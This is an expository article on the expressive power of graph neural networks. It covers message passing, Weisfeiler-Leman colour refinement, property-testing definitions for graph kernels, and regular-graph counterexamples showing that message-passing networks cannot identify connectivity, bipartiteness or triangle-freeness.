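# Testing the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks with Connectivity, Bipartiteness, Triangle-Freeness and Other Graph Properties

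## What is a graph neural network, and what does its expressive power mean?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and a graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and makes a prediction about it. Chemists use these networks to predict whether a molecule is toxic, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other uses include recommender systems and weather forecasting. The expressive power of a network is the range of graphs it can tell apart by giving them different outputs. One way to measure it is a property test, in which a researcher generates graphs that have or lack a known feature, such as being all in one piece, and trains a network to sort them. Whether the network can succeed at all depends on how it computes with a graph, and for the most common kind of network, it is known exactly which graphs it can tell apart.

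### Graphs and three of their properties

A graph *G* is a pair (*V*, *E*), where *V* is a finite set of nodes and *E* is a set of edges, each an unordered pair of distinct nodes. The neighbours of a node are the nodes that share an edge with it, and their number is the node's degree. A graph is regular when all its nodes have the same degree. A ring of five nodes is regular because every node has degree 2, but a path of five nodes is not, because its two ends have degree 1 and the other nodes have degree 2. A node may also have a feature, a vector of numbers that describes it, for example by encoding the type of an atom.

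Two graphs *G* and *H* are isomorphic when they differ only in how their nodes are numbered. Formally, there is a one-to-one correspondence φ from the nodes of *G* to the nodes of *H* such that *u* and *v* share an edge in *G* exactly when φ(*u*) and φ(*v*) share one in *H*. A graph property is a yes-or-no feature that has the same answer for all isomorphic graphs. For example, "has seven edges" is a graph property, but "node 1 has degree 3" is not, because renumbering the nodes can change the answer.

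Three properties recur in the tests, and *k-hop graph neural networks* (Nikolentzos, Dasoulas and Vazirgiannis, 2019) defines them as follows. A graph is connected if a path leads from any node to any other. A path on four nodes is therefore connected, while two separate edges on the same four nodes are not. A graph is bipartite if its nodes can be split into two groups so that every edge runs from one group to the other. A square is bipartite because each pair of opposite corners can form a group, but a triangle has no such split. A graph is triangle-free if no three of its nodes are all neighbours of one another.

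A graph is bipartite exactly when it has no cycle of odd length. Every step along an edge of a bipartite graph moves to the other group, so a walk that returns to its start must have an even number of steps. Conversely, if a graph has no odd cycles, one can form the two groups by picking a start node in each connected piece and sorting the nodes by whether their distance from it is odd or even. Since a triangle is an odd cycle, every bipartite graph is triangle-free. Some triangle-free graphs are not bipartite, such as the ring of five nodes.

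### Message passing

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, so it is poorly suited to graphs. Kostylev, in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of a 250 by 250 grid of nodes, which needs 31,250,000 weights to connect the input to a next layer of only 500 neurons. The network could not accept a larger grid, and its input would depend on how the nodes are numbered. A graph of six nodes can be numbered in 720 ways, and the network would have to learn from examples that they all describe the same graph.

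Message passing avoids these problems by running one small computation at every node. Each node *v* starts with a vector $h_v^{(0)}$, its feature, and a stack of *T* layers updates the vector. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer *t* computes

$$a_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{ h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(t)}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, a_v^{(t)}\big).$$

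Here *N*(*v*) is the set of neighbours of *v*. The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count. AGGREGATE turns the neighbours' vectors into a single vector $a_v^{(t)}$, and COMBINE merges that with the node's own previous vector. Both functions contain trainable weights, and all nodes share them, so the same network runs on graphs of any size. After *t* layers a node's vector depends only on what lies within *t* steps of it. To classify a whole graph, a last step, the readout (or pooling), combines all the node vectors into one:

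$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{ h_v^{(T)} : v \in V \}\!\}\big).$$

A node's neighbours have no inherent order, so AGGREGATE must ignore the order in which a computer stores them. If it concatenated the neighbours' vectors, two copies of the same graph with differently numbered nodes could get different outputs. Sums, means and maxima all ignore order, but they preserve different information. Suppose one node has one red and one blue neighbour, and another has two of each. A mean gives both nodes the same result because the proportions are equal, but a sum distinguishes them. A maximum loses even the proportions and records only which colours occur.

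Message-passing networks belong to a wider class, the permutation-invariant networks, whose output stays the same when the nodes are renumbered. If *X* is the array of numbers that describes a graph and *g* · *X* is the same array after a renumbering *g*, then *F*(*g* · *X*) = *F*(*X*). *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2019) studies members of this class that keep a vector for every pair of nodes, or for every group of *k* nodes, instead of one for every node. Each layer *L* satisfies *L*(*g* · *X*) = *g* · *L*(*X*), so renumbering the input only renumbers the output, and a final layer makes the output independent of the numbering. Networks on pairs can already approximate any message-passing network to any accuracy. They use more memory, since a graph of *n* nodes needs *n*² vectors for pairs and *n*³ for triples.

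### Colour refinement and the limit of message passing

The exact limit of message passing comes from an algorithm that Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968 as a test for isomorphism. (Many papers write "Lehman"; Leman preferred the other spelling, as Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, point out.) Its usual names are colour refinement and 1-WL. All nodes start with the same colour, or with a colour that encodes their feature. In every round each node receives a new colour, which depends on its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours:

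$$c^{(t)}(v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t-1)}(v),\, \{\!\{ c^{(t-1)}(u) : u \in N(v) \}\!\}\big).$$

HASH assigns different colours to different inputs. The procedure stops when a round splits no group of equally coloured nodes. The number of rounds is at most the number of nodes.

In a path of four nodes, *a*–*b*–*c*–*d*, every node starts white. The ends *a* and *d* have one white neighbour each, while *b* and *c* have two, so the first round turns the ends red and the middle nodes blue. In the second round, each red node has one blue neighbour, and each blue node has one red and one blue. Neither colour group splits, so the procedure stops. A path of five nodes takes one more round, because after the first, the central node has two blue neighbours and the nodes beside it have only one.

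To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both and counts the colours. A star with one centre and three outer nodes ends with one node of one colour and three of another, so it cannot be isomorphic to the four-node path. Equal counts do not prove that two graphs are isomorphic. In a ring, every node has two white neighbours in every round, so all the nodes keep the same colour. The same happens on every regular graph without features, so colour refinement cannot distinguish two regular graphs of the same size and degree. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, show the rounds running in parallel with the layers of a network on a five-node path and a five-node ring. The standard counterexamples to message passing are pairs of regular graphs with the same size and degree. Such pairs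 are rare, and Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants*, note that the algorithm separates most pairs of graphs.

In October 2018, Xu and colleagues and, independently, Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, posted proofs that no message-passing network can distinguish two graphs that colour refinement cannot. Nearly all later work builds on this result. The proof is by induction on the layers. Suppose that nodes with equal colours after *t* − 1 rounds always have equal vectors after *t* − 1 layers. If two nodes then receive the same colour in round *t*, their previous colours were equal, and so were the multisets of their neighbours' colours. AGGREGATE and COMBINE therefore receive the same inputs at both nodes and return the same vectors. The argument holds for any weights, so neither training nor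 enlarging the network can remove this limit.

This limit applies only when the nodes are anonymous. If each node has a unique number as a feature, all nodes start with different colours and the limit disappears. Kostylev cites a theorem by Andreas Loukas that suitable message-passing networks can then compute any yes-or-no function of the nodes on connected graphs up to a fixed size. But the numbers are arbitrary, and renumbering the nodes may change such a network's output.

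Can a message-passing network reach the limit? It can if AGGREGATE, COMBINE and READOUT are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, and if there are enough layers. Xu and colleagues designed the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, to meet this condition:

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(t)}\big)\, h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

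where MLP stands for a multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, and ε is a number that the designer fixes or the network learns. It may seem surprising that a plain sum loses nothing. Suppose one can number the possible features 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every node has fewer than *N* neighbours. Encode feature *k* as $N^{-k}$, a 1 in the *k*-th place after the point in base *N*. When the neighbours' codes add up, each place holds the number of neighbours with that feature, and one can read the whole multiset off the digits. The MLP of the previous layer can approximate such an encoding. The factor 1 + ε keeps the node itself apart from its neighbours: without it, a red node with one blue neighbour and a blue node with one red neighbour would produce the same sum.

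GIN matches colour refinement in the sense that, for any two graphs colour refinement separates, some GIN separates them too. No single GIN separates all such pairs, because its number of layers is fixed while colour refinement may need more and more rounds as graphs grow.

### Colouring pairs, and a confusion of numbers

Folklore 2-WL is a stronger procedure that colours ordered pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. A pair (*u*, *v*) starts with one of three colours, according to whether *u* and *v* are the same node, neighbours, or neither (features, if there are any, add further colours). In each round the procedure goes through every node *w* of the graph and notes the colours of (*w*, *v*) and (*u*, *w*) together:

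$$c^{(t)}(u,v) = \mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t-1)}(u,v),\, \{\!\{ \big(c^{(t-1)}(w,v),\, c^{(t-1)}(u,w)\big) : w \in V \}\!\}\big).$$

One round is enough to detect triangles. If *u* and *v* are neighbours and some *w* contributes the combination (edge, edge), then *u*, *v* and *w* form a triangle. The extra power makes each round slower, since it examines *n* candidates for each of *n*² pairs.

A rival version, the oblivious one, also colours pairs but puts the colours of all the (*w*, *v*) into one multiset and those of all the (*u*, *w*) into another. It thereby loses the information about which two colours came from the same *w*; hence the name, which *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The loss is severe. Huang and Villar show that oblivious 2-WL separates no more graphs than colour refinement does, and that from *k* = 3 upwards oblivious *k*-WL has exactly the power of folklore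 (*k* − 1)-WL. The same power therefore goes by two numbers:

| Procedure | Folklore numbering | Oblivious numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Colour refinement | 1-WL | 1-WL and 2-WL |
| Folklore colouring of pairs | 2-WL | 3-WL |
| Folklore colouring of triples | 3-WL | 4-WL |

Graph-learning papers usually use the oblivious numbering, according to *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Relational* (2022), so "3-WL power" in such a paper means the power of folklore 2-WL. *The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses "*k*-WL" for the folklore version and "*k*-OWL" for the oblivious one.

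### Expressing, learning and generalising

The theorems about colour refinement concern what a network can express, meaning whether some setting of its weights gives the right answer. Nikolentzos and colleagues say that a network identifies a graph property if it never gives the same representation to two graphs of the same size when one has the property and the other lacks it. If even one such pair has equal colour counts, no message-passing network with anonymous nodes can identify the property.

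A network that can express a property may still fail to learn it. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples, and it may never reach suitable weights even if they exist. Kostylev makes this point about existence theorems in general. A network may also fail to generalise, meaning that it is right about every graph in its training set but wrong about new ones. Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024), in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning*, complain that theorists have concentrated on expressive power and neglected learning and generalisation. They point out that several networks with exactly the power of colour refinement perform differently in practice, and that the best one depends on the task.

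Statistical learning theory offers a partial way of pulling these sources of error apart. Let *R*(*f*) be the expected error of a network *f* on new graphs, $\mathcal F$ the set of all networks with a given architecture, and $\hat f$ the one with the lowest error on *m* training graphs. Ayday and colleagues give the bound

$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f) \;+\; O\Big(\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F) + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/m}\Big),$$

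which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the best error that any weights can achieve, so it measures expressing. The rest is the cost of having only *m* examples. It includes $\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F)$, a measure of how well the architecture can fit random labels, which for *L* layers of width *d* and a maximum degree *b* grows at most like *dLb*/√*m*. A richer architecture can thus lower the first term and raise the second. Learning is missing from the formula altogether, since $\hat f$ is by definition the network that perfect training would find. Ayday and colleagues also concede that such bounds are loose and fail to explain how trained networks behave.

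A graph neural network can fit its training data and still generalise poorly. In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) replaced increasing shares of the labels in three real-world graph datasets with random ones. The training loss still fell to zero, but the error on test graphs rose sharply. In a second experiment, the labels depended on the number of cycles in a graph. Message-passing networks with cycle counts among their node features had the lowest test error, and the most expressive networks overfitted. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, observed that more expressive architectures often generalise better. To explain the difference, Maskey and colleagues propose that extra power helps when it captures the structure the labels depend on, and otherwise only makes memorising easier.

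New graphs may also be larger than any in the training set, and most theorems about expressive power hold only up to a fixed graph size. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, give conditions under which a network trained on a finite set of small graphs can generalise to graphs of every size, for tasks such as finding shortest paths. Their guarantee applies once the training loss, which includes a penalty on networks whose output can change too abruptly, falls below a threshold. It does not establish that gradient descent will bring the loss that low. As of August 2026, *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists a joint theory of expressive power, learning and generalisation as an open problem.

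## Where did the idea of testing graph properties come from?

The tests take their name and first definitions from property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science that deals with objects too large to read in full. An algorithm must look at all of a graph to be certain that it is connected, which may take too long if the graph has a billion nodes. In property testing, the algorithm only has to accept graphs that have the property and reject graphs that are far from having it. It may give either answer for the graphs in between, so it can often decide from a few small samples.

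### Deciding from local samples

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron began the study of graph property testing in the 1990s. They measured the distance between two graphs as the share of all node pairs on which the graphs differ. This measure suits dense graphs, which contain a sizeable share of the possible edges, but it makes some properties trivial to test. Any graph on *n* nodes can be connected by adding fewer than *n* edges, a vanishing share of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs as *n* grows. Every large graph is therefore close to being connected, so a connectivity tester can accept all large graphs.

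Goldreich and Ron (2000), in *Property Testing in Bounded Degree Graphs*, introduced a model for sparse graphs. No node has more than *d* neighbours, and *d* stays fixed as the graphs grow. The algorithm knows *n* and *d*, and it may ask for the *i*-th neighbour of any node *v*. Each such question is a query, and the aim is to use few of them. Let Δ(*G*, *H*) be the smallest number of edges that one must add or delete to turn *G* into a copy of *H*. A graph *G* on *n* nodes is ε-far from a property if

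$$\Delta(G,H) > \varepsilon d n \quad \text{for every } H \text{ on } n \text{ nodes, with degrees at most } d, \text{ that has the property.}$$

A tester must accept every graph that has the property with probability at least 2/3, and reject every ε-far graph with probability at least 2/3. (Goldreich and Ron count each changed edge twice, once at either end. The constants below follow the later convention above and therefore differ from theirs by a factor of two.)

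Their tester for connectivity rests on a counting argument. If a graph has only a few connected pieces, a few edge changes can join them up. A graph that is ε-far from connected must therefore have many pieces, in fact more than ε*dn*/2. These pieces share *n* nodes between them, so at least ε*dn*/4 of them have fewer than 4/(ε*d*) nodes. The tester picks 8/(ε*d*) nodes at random and explores outwards from each until it has seen 4/(ε*d*) nodes or has run out of new ones. If it runs out, it has found a piece cut off from the rest, and it rejects the graph. A random node lies in a small piece with probability at least ε*d*/4, so the chance of missing them all is at most

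$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon d}{4}\Big)^{8/(\varepsilon d)} < e^{-2} \approx 0.14.$$

With *d* = 3 and ε = 0.1, the tester needs 27 starting nodes and checks at most 14 nodes around each, whether the graph has a thousand nodes or a billion.

Goldreich and Ron also give a practical reason for tolerating errors on the graphs in between. If the graph represents a design and each changed edge costs money, the tester may accept a bad design, but only one that is cheap to repair.

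### From testers to graph kernels

Before graph neural networks, researchers usually classified graphs with a graph kernel, a function κ(*G*, *H*) that measures how similar two graphs are. A kernel turns each graph into a feature vector φ(*G*), typically a list of counts, and κ(*G*, *H*) is the inner product of the two vectors. This lets standard methods such as support vector machines work with graphs. By 2018 researchers had proposed many kernels, often arguing that a new one captured structure that earlier ones ignored. In *A Property Testing Framework for the Theoretical Expressivity of Graph Kernels*, Kriege, Morris and colleagues (2018) pointed out that nobody had made this argument precise. They used property testing to do so.

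They first remove the effect of a vector's length by taking the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors:

$$\hat\kappa(G,H) = \frac{\kappa(G,H)}{\sqrt{\kappa(G,G)\,\kappa(H,H)}}.$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Two definitions follow.

- A kernel **identifies** a property if $\hat\kappa(G,H) < 1$ whenever *G* has the property and *H*, a graph of the same size, lacks it.
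- A kernel **distinguishes** a property if for every ε > 0 and every degree bound *d* there is a δ > 0 such that $\hat\kappa(G,H) \le 1-\delta$ whenever *G* has the property and *H*, a graph of the same size, is ε-far from it. The gap δ may depend on ε and *d*, but not on the number of nodes.

Distinguishing is the stricter requirement, even though it seems to leave out graphs that narrowly miss the property. Any given graph without the property is ε-far from it once ε is small enough, so its angle to the graphs with the property cannot be zero.

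Why not simply ask for a fixed gap between all graphs with the property and all graphs without it? Kriege and colleagues show with a small example that this asks too much. Let *G* be a path on *n* nodes, and let *H* be a path on *n* − 1 nodes plus one isolated node. *G* is connected and *H* is not. The shortest-path kernel counts the pairs of nodes at each distance, which gives the vectors (*n* − 1, *n* − 2, …, 1) and (*n* − 2, …, 1, 0). Their cosine satisfies

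$$\hat\kappa(G,H)^2 = 1 - \frac{3}{4n^2-8n+3}.$$

The angle is about 17 degrees for *n* = 4, 5.5 degrees for *n* = 10 and half a degree for *n* = 100, so no fixed δ works for all sizes. But *H* is only one edge short of being connected, and one edge exceeds ε*dn* only while *n* is below 1/(ε*d*), which is 50 for *d* = 2 and ε = 0.01. On larger graphs, the kernel no longer has to distinguish the pair. The difficulty is general because a single edge can decide whether a graph has a property while hardly changing the counts that a kernel relies on.

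### Five kernels and four properties

Kriege and colleagues applied the definitions to four established kernels and to one of their own, the *k*-disc kernel. The Weisfeiler-Leman subtree kernel counts how many nodes receive each colour in each round of colour refinement. The random walk kernel counts the walks that two graphs have in common. The graphlet kernel counts how often each pattern of edges occurs across all sets of *k* nodes, for a small *k* such as 3, 4 or 5. Besides connectivity, bipartiteness and triangle-freeness, they considered planarity, which is whether a graph can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing edges.

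| Property | Weisfeiler-Leman subtree | Random walk | Shortest path | Graphlet | *k*-disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | not identified | not identified | distinguished | not identified | distinguished |
| Planarity | not identified | not identified | not identified | not identified | distinguished |
| Bipartiteness | not identified | not identified | not identified | not identified | (empty) |
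| Triangle-freeness | not identified | not identified | not identified | identified only | distinguished |

The Weisfeiler-Leman and random walk kernels fail on all four properties because each gives the same vector to any two regular graphs of equal size and degree. However, the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel does identify cycle-freeness, because a graph without cycles shares its vector only with copies of itself. Morris (2019) notes this in *Learning with Graphs*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the framework with fuller proofs.

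The shortest-path kernel succeeds on connectivity because a graph that is ε-far from connected has many small pieces. A node in one of these pieces has no path to nearly all other nodes, so a fixed share of all node pairs is disconnected, while a connected graph has none. The proof adds the number of disconnected pairs to the feature vector. The kernel still fails on the path example, where the isolated node accounts for only *n* − 1 of roughly *n*²/2 pairs.

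The graphlet kernel sees triangles, since a triangle-free graph has a zero wherever a pattern contains one. Yet it cannot distinguish any property at all. In a large sparse graph, almost every set of *k* nodes has no edges among its members, and the share of such empty sets is at least

$$1-\frac{d\,k(k-1)}{2(n-1)}.$$

For *d* = 3, *k* = 3 and *n* = 1,000, this is 99.1%. The count of empty sets far exceeds all the other counts, so the vectors of all graphs of bounded degree converge to the same direction as *n* grows.

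The *k*-disc kernel avoids this by counting only connected patterns. The *k*-disc of a node *v* is the part of the graph within *k* steps of *v*, including all edges among those nodes. The kernel records the share of nodes whose disc has each possible shape, and compares two graphs by the inner product of these shares. With *d* and *k* fixed, the number of possible shapes does not depend on *n*, and computing the kernel takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

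For connectivity, a radius of *k* ≥ 4/(ε*d*) is enough. An ε-far graph has at least ε*dn*/4 connected components with fewer than 4/(ε*d*) nodes, and the disc around any node in such a component contains exactly that component. In a larger connected graph, every disc of that radius has at least 4/(ε*d*) nodes, so none of these smaller discs occur. The two sets of frequencies therefore differ by at least ε*d*/4, regardless of graph size. Goldreich and Ron's tester relies on the same argument but uses random samples instead of a table of frequencies.

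Triangle-freeness needs only *k* = 1, because in a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free, at least 2ε*n* nodes have a triangle in their disc. For planarity, Kriege and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that a sufficient radius exists for every ε and *d*. This result is less obvious than the other two, because planarity seems to be a global property, and researchers had argued that kernels capture either local or global structure but not both.

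The radius for connectivity and planarity depends on ε, so each of these entries stands for a family of kernels. With *d* = 3 and ε = 0.01, the bound for connectivity is already 134 steps. No fixed radius identifies connectivity on graphs of every size. A ring of 4*k* + 4 nodes has the same *k*-discs as two rings of 2*k* + 2 nodes each, because every node's *k*-disc is a path of 2*k* + 1 nodes.

### The empty cell for bipartiteness

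Kriege and colleagues left the cell for the *k*-disc kernel and bipartiteness blank without comment, and Morris did the same a year later. The likely reason is a lower bound by Goldreich and Ron, who proved that testing bipartiteness in the bounded-degree model requires at least √*n*/4 queries, even for *d* = 3 and a fixed ε.

Their proof compares two ways of building a random graph. Both start from a ring through all *n* nodes, with *n* even, and add *n*/2 edges that pair up the nodes, so every node has degree 3. The first allows any pairing. In almost every graph built this way, any split of the nodes into two groups leaves at least *n*/64 edges with both ends in the same group, so the graph is far from bipartite. The second only pairs nodes at an odd distance along the ring. Every cycle then has even length, so the graph is bipartite.

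To tell the two apart, an algorithm has to find a cycle, and short cycles are rare in both. Each query most likely leads to a new node. The algorithm needs about √*n* queries to have a fair chance of returning to a known node, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. With fewer than √*n*/4 queries, the probability that the explored part has no cycle is at least 3/4, and a region without cycles looks the same in both constructions. In the dense model, by contrast, a constant number of queries is enough to test bipartiteness.

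The step from this bound to the kernel is an inference; Kriege and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. Suppose that for some *d*, and some ε small enough for the bound to apply, there were a radius *k*, independent of *n*, at which the kernel kept a fixed gap δ between bipartite graphs and graphs ε-far from bipartite. A tester could then pick a fixed number of random nodes, explore their *k*-discs, estimate the frequencies of the shapes, and check whether any bipartite graph on *n* nodes has frequencies close to the estimate. The gap δ determines how precise the estimate must be, and neither that precision nor the size of a disc depends on *n*. The tester would need only a constant number of queries, which contradicts the bound for large *n*. So the cell should read "not distinguished" for any fixed radius.

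Conversely, Fichtenberger, Peng and Sohler (2019) show in *Every Testable (Infinite) Property of Bounded-Degree Graphs Contains an Infinite Hyperfinite Subproperty* that any tester with a constant number of queries can be converted into one that only estimates the frequencies of *k*-discs.

### From a gap to a learning guarantee

A graph kernel can distinguish a property without enabling a classifier to learn it. Kriege and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 for two isomorphic graphs and 0 for any other pair. This kernel distinguishes every property with the largest possible gap. But if a new graph is not isomorphic to any training example, its kernel value with each of them is 0, so a classifier cannot use the kernel to predict whether the graph has the property.

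They do prove a guarantee under stronger assumptions for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new graph the label of the most similar training graph. The guarantee requires that every graph either has the property or is ε-far from it, that the kernel distinguishes the property with gap δ, and that its feature vectors have a fixed number *D* of components. If the vectors are scaled to length 1, those of two graphs with different labels are at least Δ = √(2δ) apart, where Δ is a distance between vectors rather than a number of edge changes. A new graph closer than Δ to some training graph therefore gets the right label.

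The rest is a matter of having enough training graphs to cover the space. One can cover the unit sphere in *D* dimensions with *B* = (1 + 6/Δ)<sup>*D*</sup> balls of radius Δ/3. If the training set contains at least

$$m \ge \frac{B}{\lambda}\ln\frac{B}{\lambda}$$

graphs, the classifier labels a new graph correctly with probability 1 − λ. The number *m* does not depend on how large the graphs are, provided that *D* and δ do not. The isomorphism kernel gains nothing from the theorem because it needs a separate dimension for every graph up to renumbering, and the number of these explodes as *n* grows.

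The bound is too large to be useful in practice. With only ten dimensions and δ = 0.02, *B* is about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and the *k*-disc kernel has far more than ten dimensions for all but the smallest *d* and *k*. Morris therefore lists a more realistic learning setting among the tasks for future work.

### How the meaning shifted

In 2019, Nikolentzos and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They credited both Goldreich and Kriege's group but adopted only half of the framework, the definition of identifying. They also dropped the angles, so any difference between two vectors counts, however small. Their definition includes neither ε-far graphs nor a gap that holds for all graph sizes.

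Later the same year, *Coloring graph neural networks for node disambiguation* (Dasoulas, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2019) used "graph property testing" for a set of classification tasks on synthetic graphs. In these experiments, a network reads the whole graph and a researcher measures how often it is right. The phrase had previously referred to an algorithm that reads a small part of a graph and comes with a guarantee for every input.

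The choice of graphs changed as well. For connectivity and bipartiteness, Dasoulas and colleagues made the opposite class by adding one edge to each graph, to keep its other characteristics the same. *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar to make the task hard. In its GraphPerturb datasets, each graph with a property has a counterpart without it that differs in only one or two edges. These datasets cover 16 other properties, such as transitivity, on directed graphs of 5 to 30 nodes. Nikolentzos and colleagues instead used regular graphs, which would become irregular if a single edge were added.

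Property testing leaves out near misses, such as graphs one edge away from having a property. With 20 nodes and a degree bound of 10, one edge exceeds ε*dn* only if ε is below 0.005. Near misses are a fair choice for studying what a network can express, because identifying a property means getting every graph right, including these. The negative results about kernels also remain relevant, since a failure to identify a property does not involve ε. The nearest-neighbour guarantee does not carry over to datasets of near misses, because it assumes that for some fixed ε none occur.

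One also cannot expect the gap on near misses to stay fixed as graphs grow. A lemma of Fichtenberger and colleagues implies that changing one edge shifts the *k*-disc frequencies by less than 6*d*<sup>*k*</sup>/*n* in total. Even the *k*-disc kernel, the strongest in the table, therefore gives a large graph and its one-edge neighbour almost the same vector. The bound is uninformative on 20 nodes, because one edge can change the *k*-disc of every node. A classifier that easily separates near misses on small graphs may therefore still face a vanishing gap on large ones.

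## Which properties can message-passing networks not identify, and why?

No message-passing network with anonymous nodes can identify connectivity, bipartiteness, triangle-freeness or planarity. Two pairs of six-node graphs are enough to prove this, because any such network gives both graphs in a pair the same output, whatever its weights. Limited depth also prevents networks from identifying some properties of large graphs, even if every node has a unique identifier, because a network with *L* layers carries information only *L* steps.

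### Two pairs of graphs on six nodes

The proof rests on a lemma about regular graphs, the counterpart for networks of what colour refinement does on them. Let *G* and *H* each have *n* nodes, all of degree *d*, and let every node of both graphs start with the same vector. If all 2*n* nodes share a vector *x* after *t* − 1 layers, layer *t* computes

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(t)}\big(x,\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(t)}(\{\!\{\underbrace{x,\dots,x}_{d}\}\!\})\big),$$

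which is the same for every node *v*. By induction, the readout receives *n* copies of one vector from either graph and returns the same result. Nikolentzos and colleagues point out that the lemma also covers starting features that depend on a node's degree, since all the degrees are equal.

A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes of degree 2, so message-passing networks cannot tell them apart. The ring is connected, bipartite and triangle-free, and the pair of triangles is none of these, so no message-passing network can identify any of the three properties.

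For bipartiteness and triangle-freeness, Nikolentzos and colleagues use a different pair of graphs, both connected. One is the triangular prism, which is two triangles with an edge between each pair of matching corners. The other is the complete bipartite graph *K*<sub>3,3</sub>, which has two groups of three nodes, with every node joined to all three nodes in the other group. Every node in both graphs has degree 3. The prism contains triangles, so it is not bipartite, while *K*<sub>3,3</sub> is bipartite and so has no triangles. Message-passing networks therefore fail to identify these two properties even if every graph in the test is connected.

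The prism and *K*<sub>3,3</sub> also differ in planarity, which *A Property Testing Framework for the Theoretical Expressivity of Graph Kernels* had already used to show the limits of graph kernels. The prism can be drawn without crossings by placing one triangle inside the other, but *K*<sub>3,3</sub> cannot. By Euler's formula, such a drawing of *K*<sub>3,3</sub> would divide the plane into 9 − 6 + 2 = 5 regions. Each region would have at least four edges on its border, because the graph has no triangles. Since each edge borders at most two regions, the graph would need at least ten edges, but it has only nine.

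Deleting every edge and joining the nodes that were not neighbours turns one pair into the other. The six-node ring becomes the prism, and the two triangles become *K*<sub>3,3</sub>.

To prove that a message-passing network cannot identify a property, it is enough to find one pair of graphs that the network cannot distinguish, where only one has the property. But such pairs are rare, so the network may still be right about nearly all graphs in a random sample.

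### Counterexamples that are not regular

The problem also affects graphs that are not regular, although the proof is shorter for regular ones. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues, 2018) uses a construction that starts from two copies of a graph. It removes the same edge, between nodes *u* and *v*, from both copies, then joins each copy's *u* to the other copy's *v*. Every node still has neighbours of the same colours as before, because any node that lost a neighbour gained the other copy of that neighbour. By induction, the colours stay the same in every round.

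If the original graph is connected and the removed edge lay on a cycle, each copy stays connected without that edge, and the new edges join the two copies. The resulting graph is connected but has the same colour counts as two separate copies of the original. Every connected graph with a cycle therefore yields a counterexample for connectivity. For a triangle, the construction gives the six-node ring.

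Message-passing networks cannot identify these properties because anonymous messages carry no record of the nodes they have passed through. A message that takes three steps in one direction returns to its starting node on a triangle but reaches the opposite node on a ring of six, and the receiving node gets the same vector in both cases. Kostylev describes a network as working on the unravelling of a graph, which is the tree of all walks that start at a node and therefore has no cycles.

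A counterexample can also consist of two connected, irregular graphs. One such pair is the prism with one of the three edges between its triangles removed, and *K*<sub>3,3</sub> with any edge removed. Each graph has two nodes of degree 2 and four of degree 3. In both, each node of degree 2 has two neighbours of degree 3, and each node of degree 3 has one neighbour of degree 2 and two of degree 3. Colour refinement therefore stops after one round with the same colour counts for both graphs, although the first contains two triangles and the second is bipartite.

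### Cycles, distances and cliques

Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, give several more quantities that message-passing networks cannot identify. They compare two separate squares with a ring of eight nodes, which these networks cannot tell apart. The girth, or length of the shortest cycle, is four in the squares and eight in the ring. The length of the longest cycle also differs, and so does the number of cycles, since the squares form two and the ring only one.

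They use the same pair for the diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes, and for the radius, the smallest distance within which some node can reach all the others. This example is less convincing because the two squares form a disconnected graph, whose diameter is usually taken to be infinite. But the regular-graph lemma also gives connected examples. A cube has eight nodes of degree 3 and diameter 3. A ring of eight nodes with an extra edge between each pair of opposite nodes also has degree 3 throughout, but its diameter is 2. In both graphs the radius equals the diameter, so the radius differs too.

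Garg and colleagues also cover cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all neighbours of one another. For example, one graph could consist of two separate four-node cliques and the other could be a cube. Both graphs have eight nodes of degree 3, but the cube contains no triangles and therefore no four-node clique.

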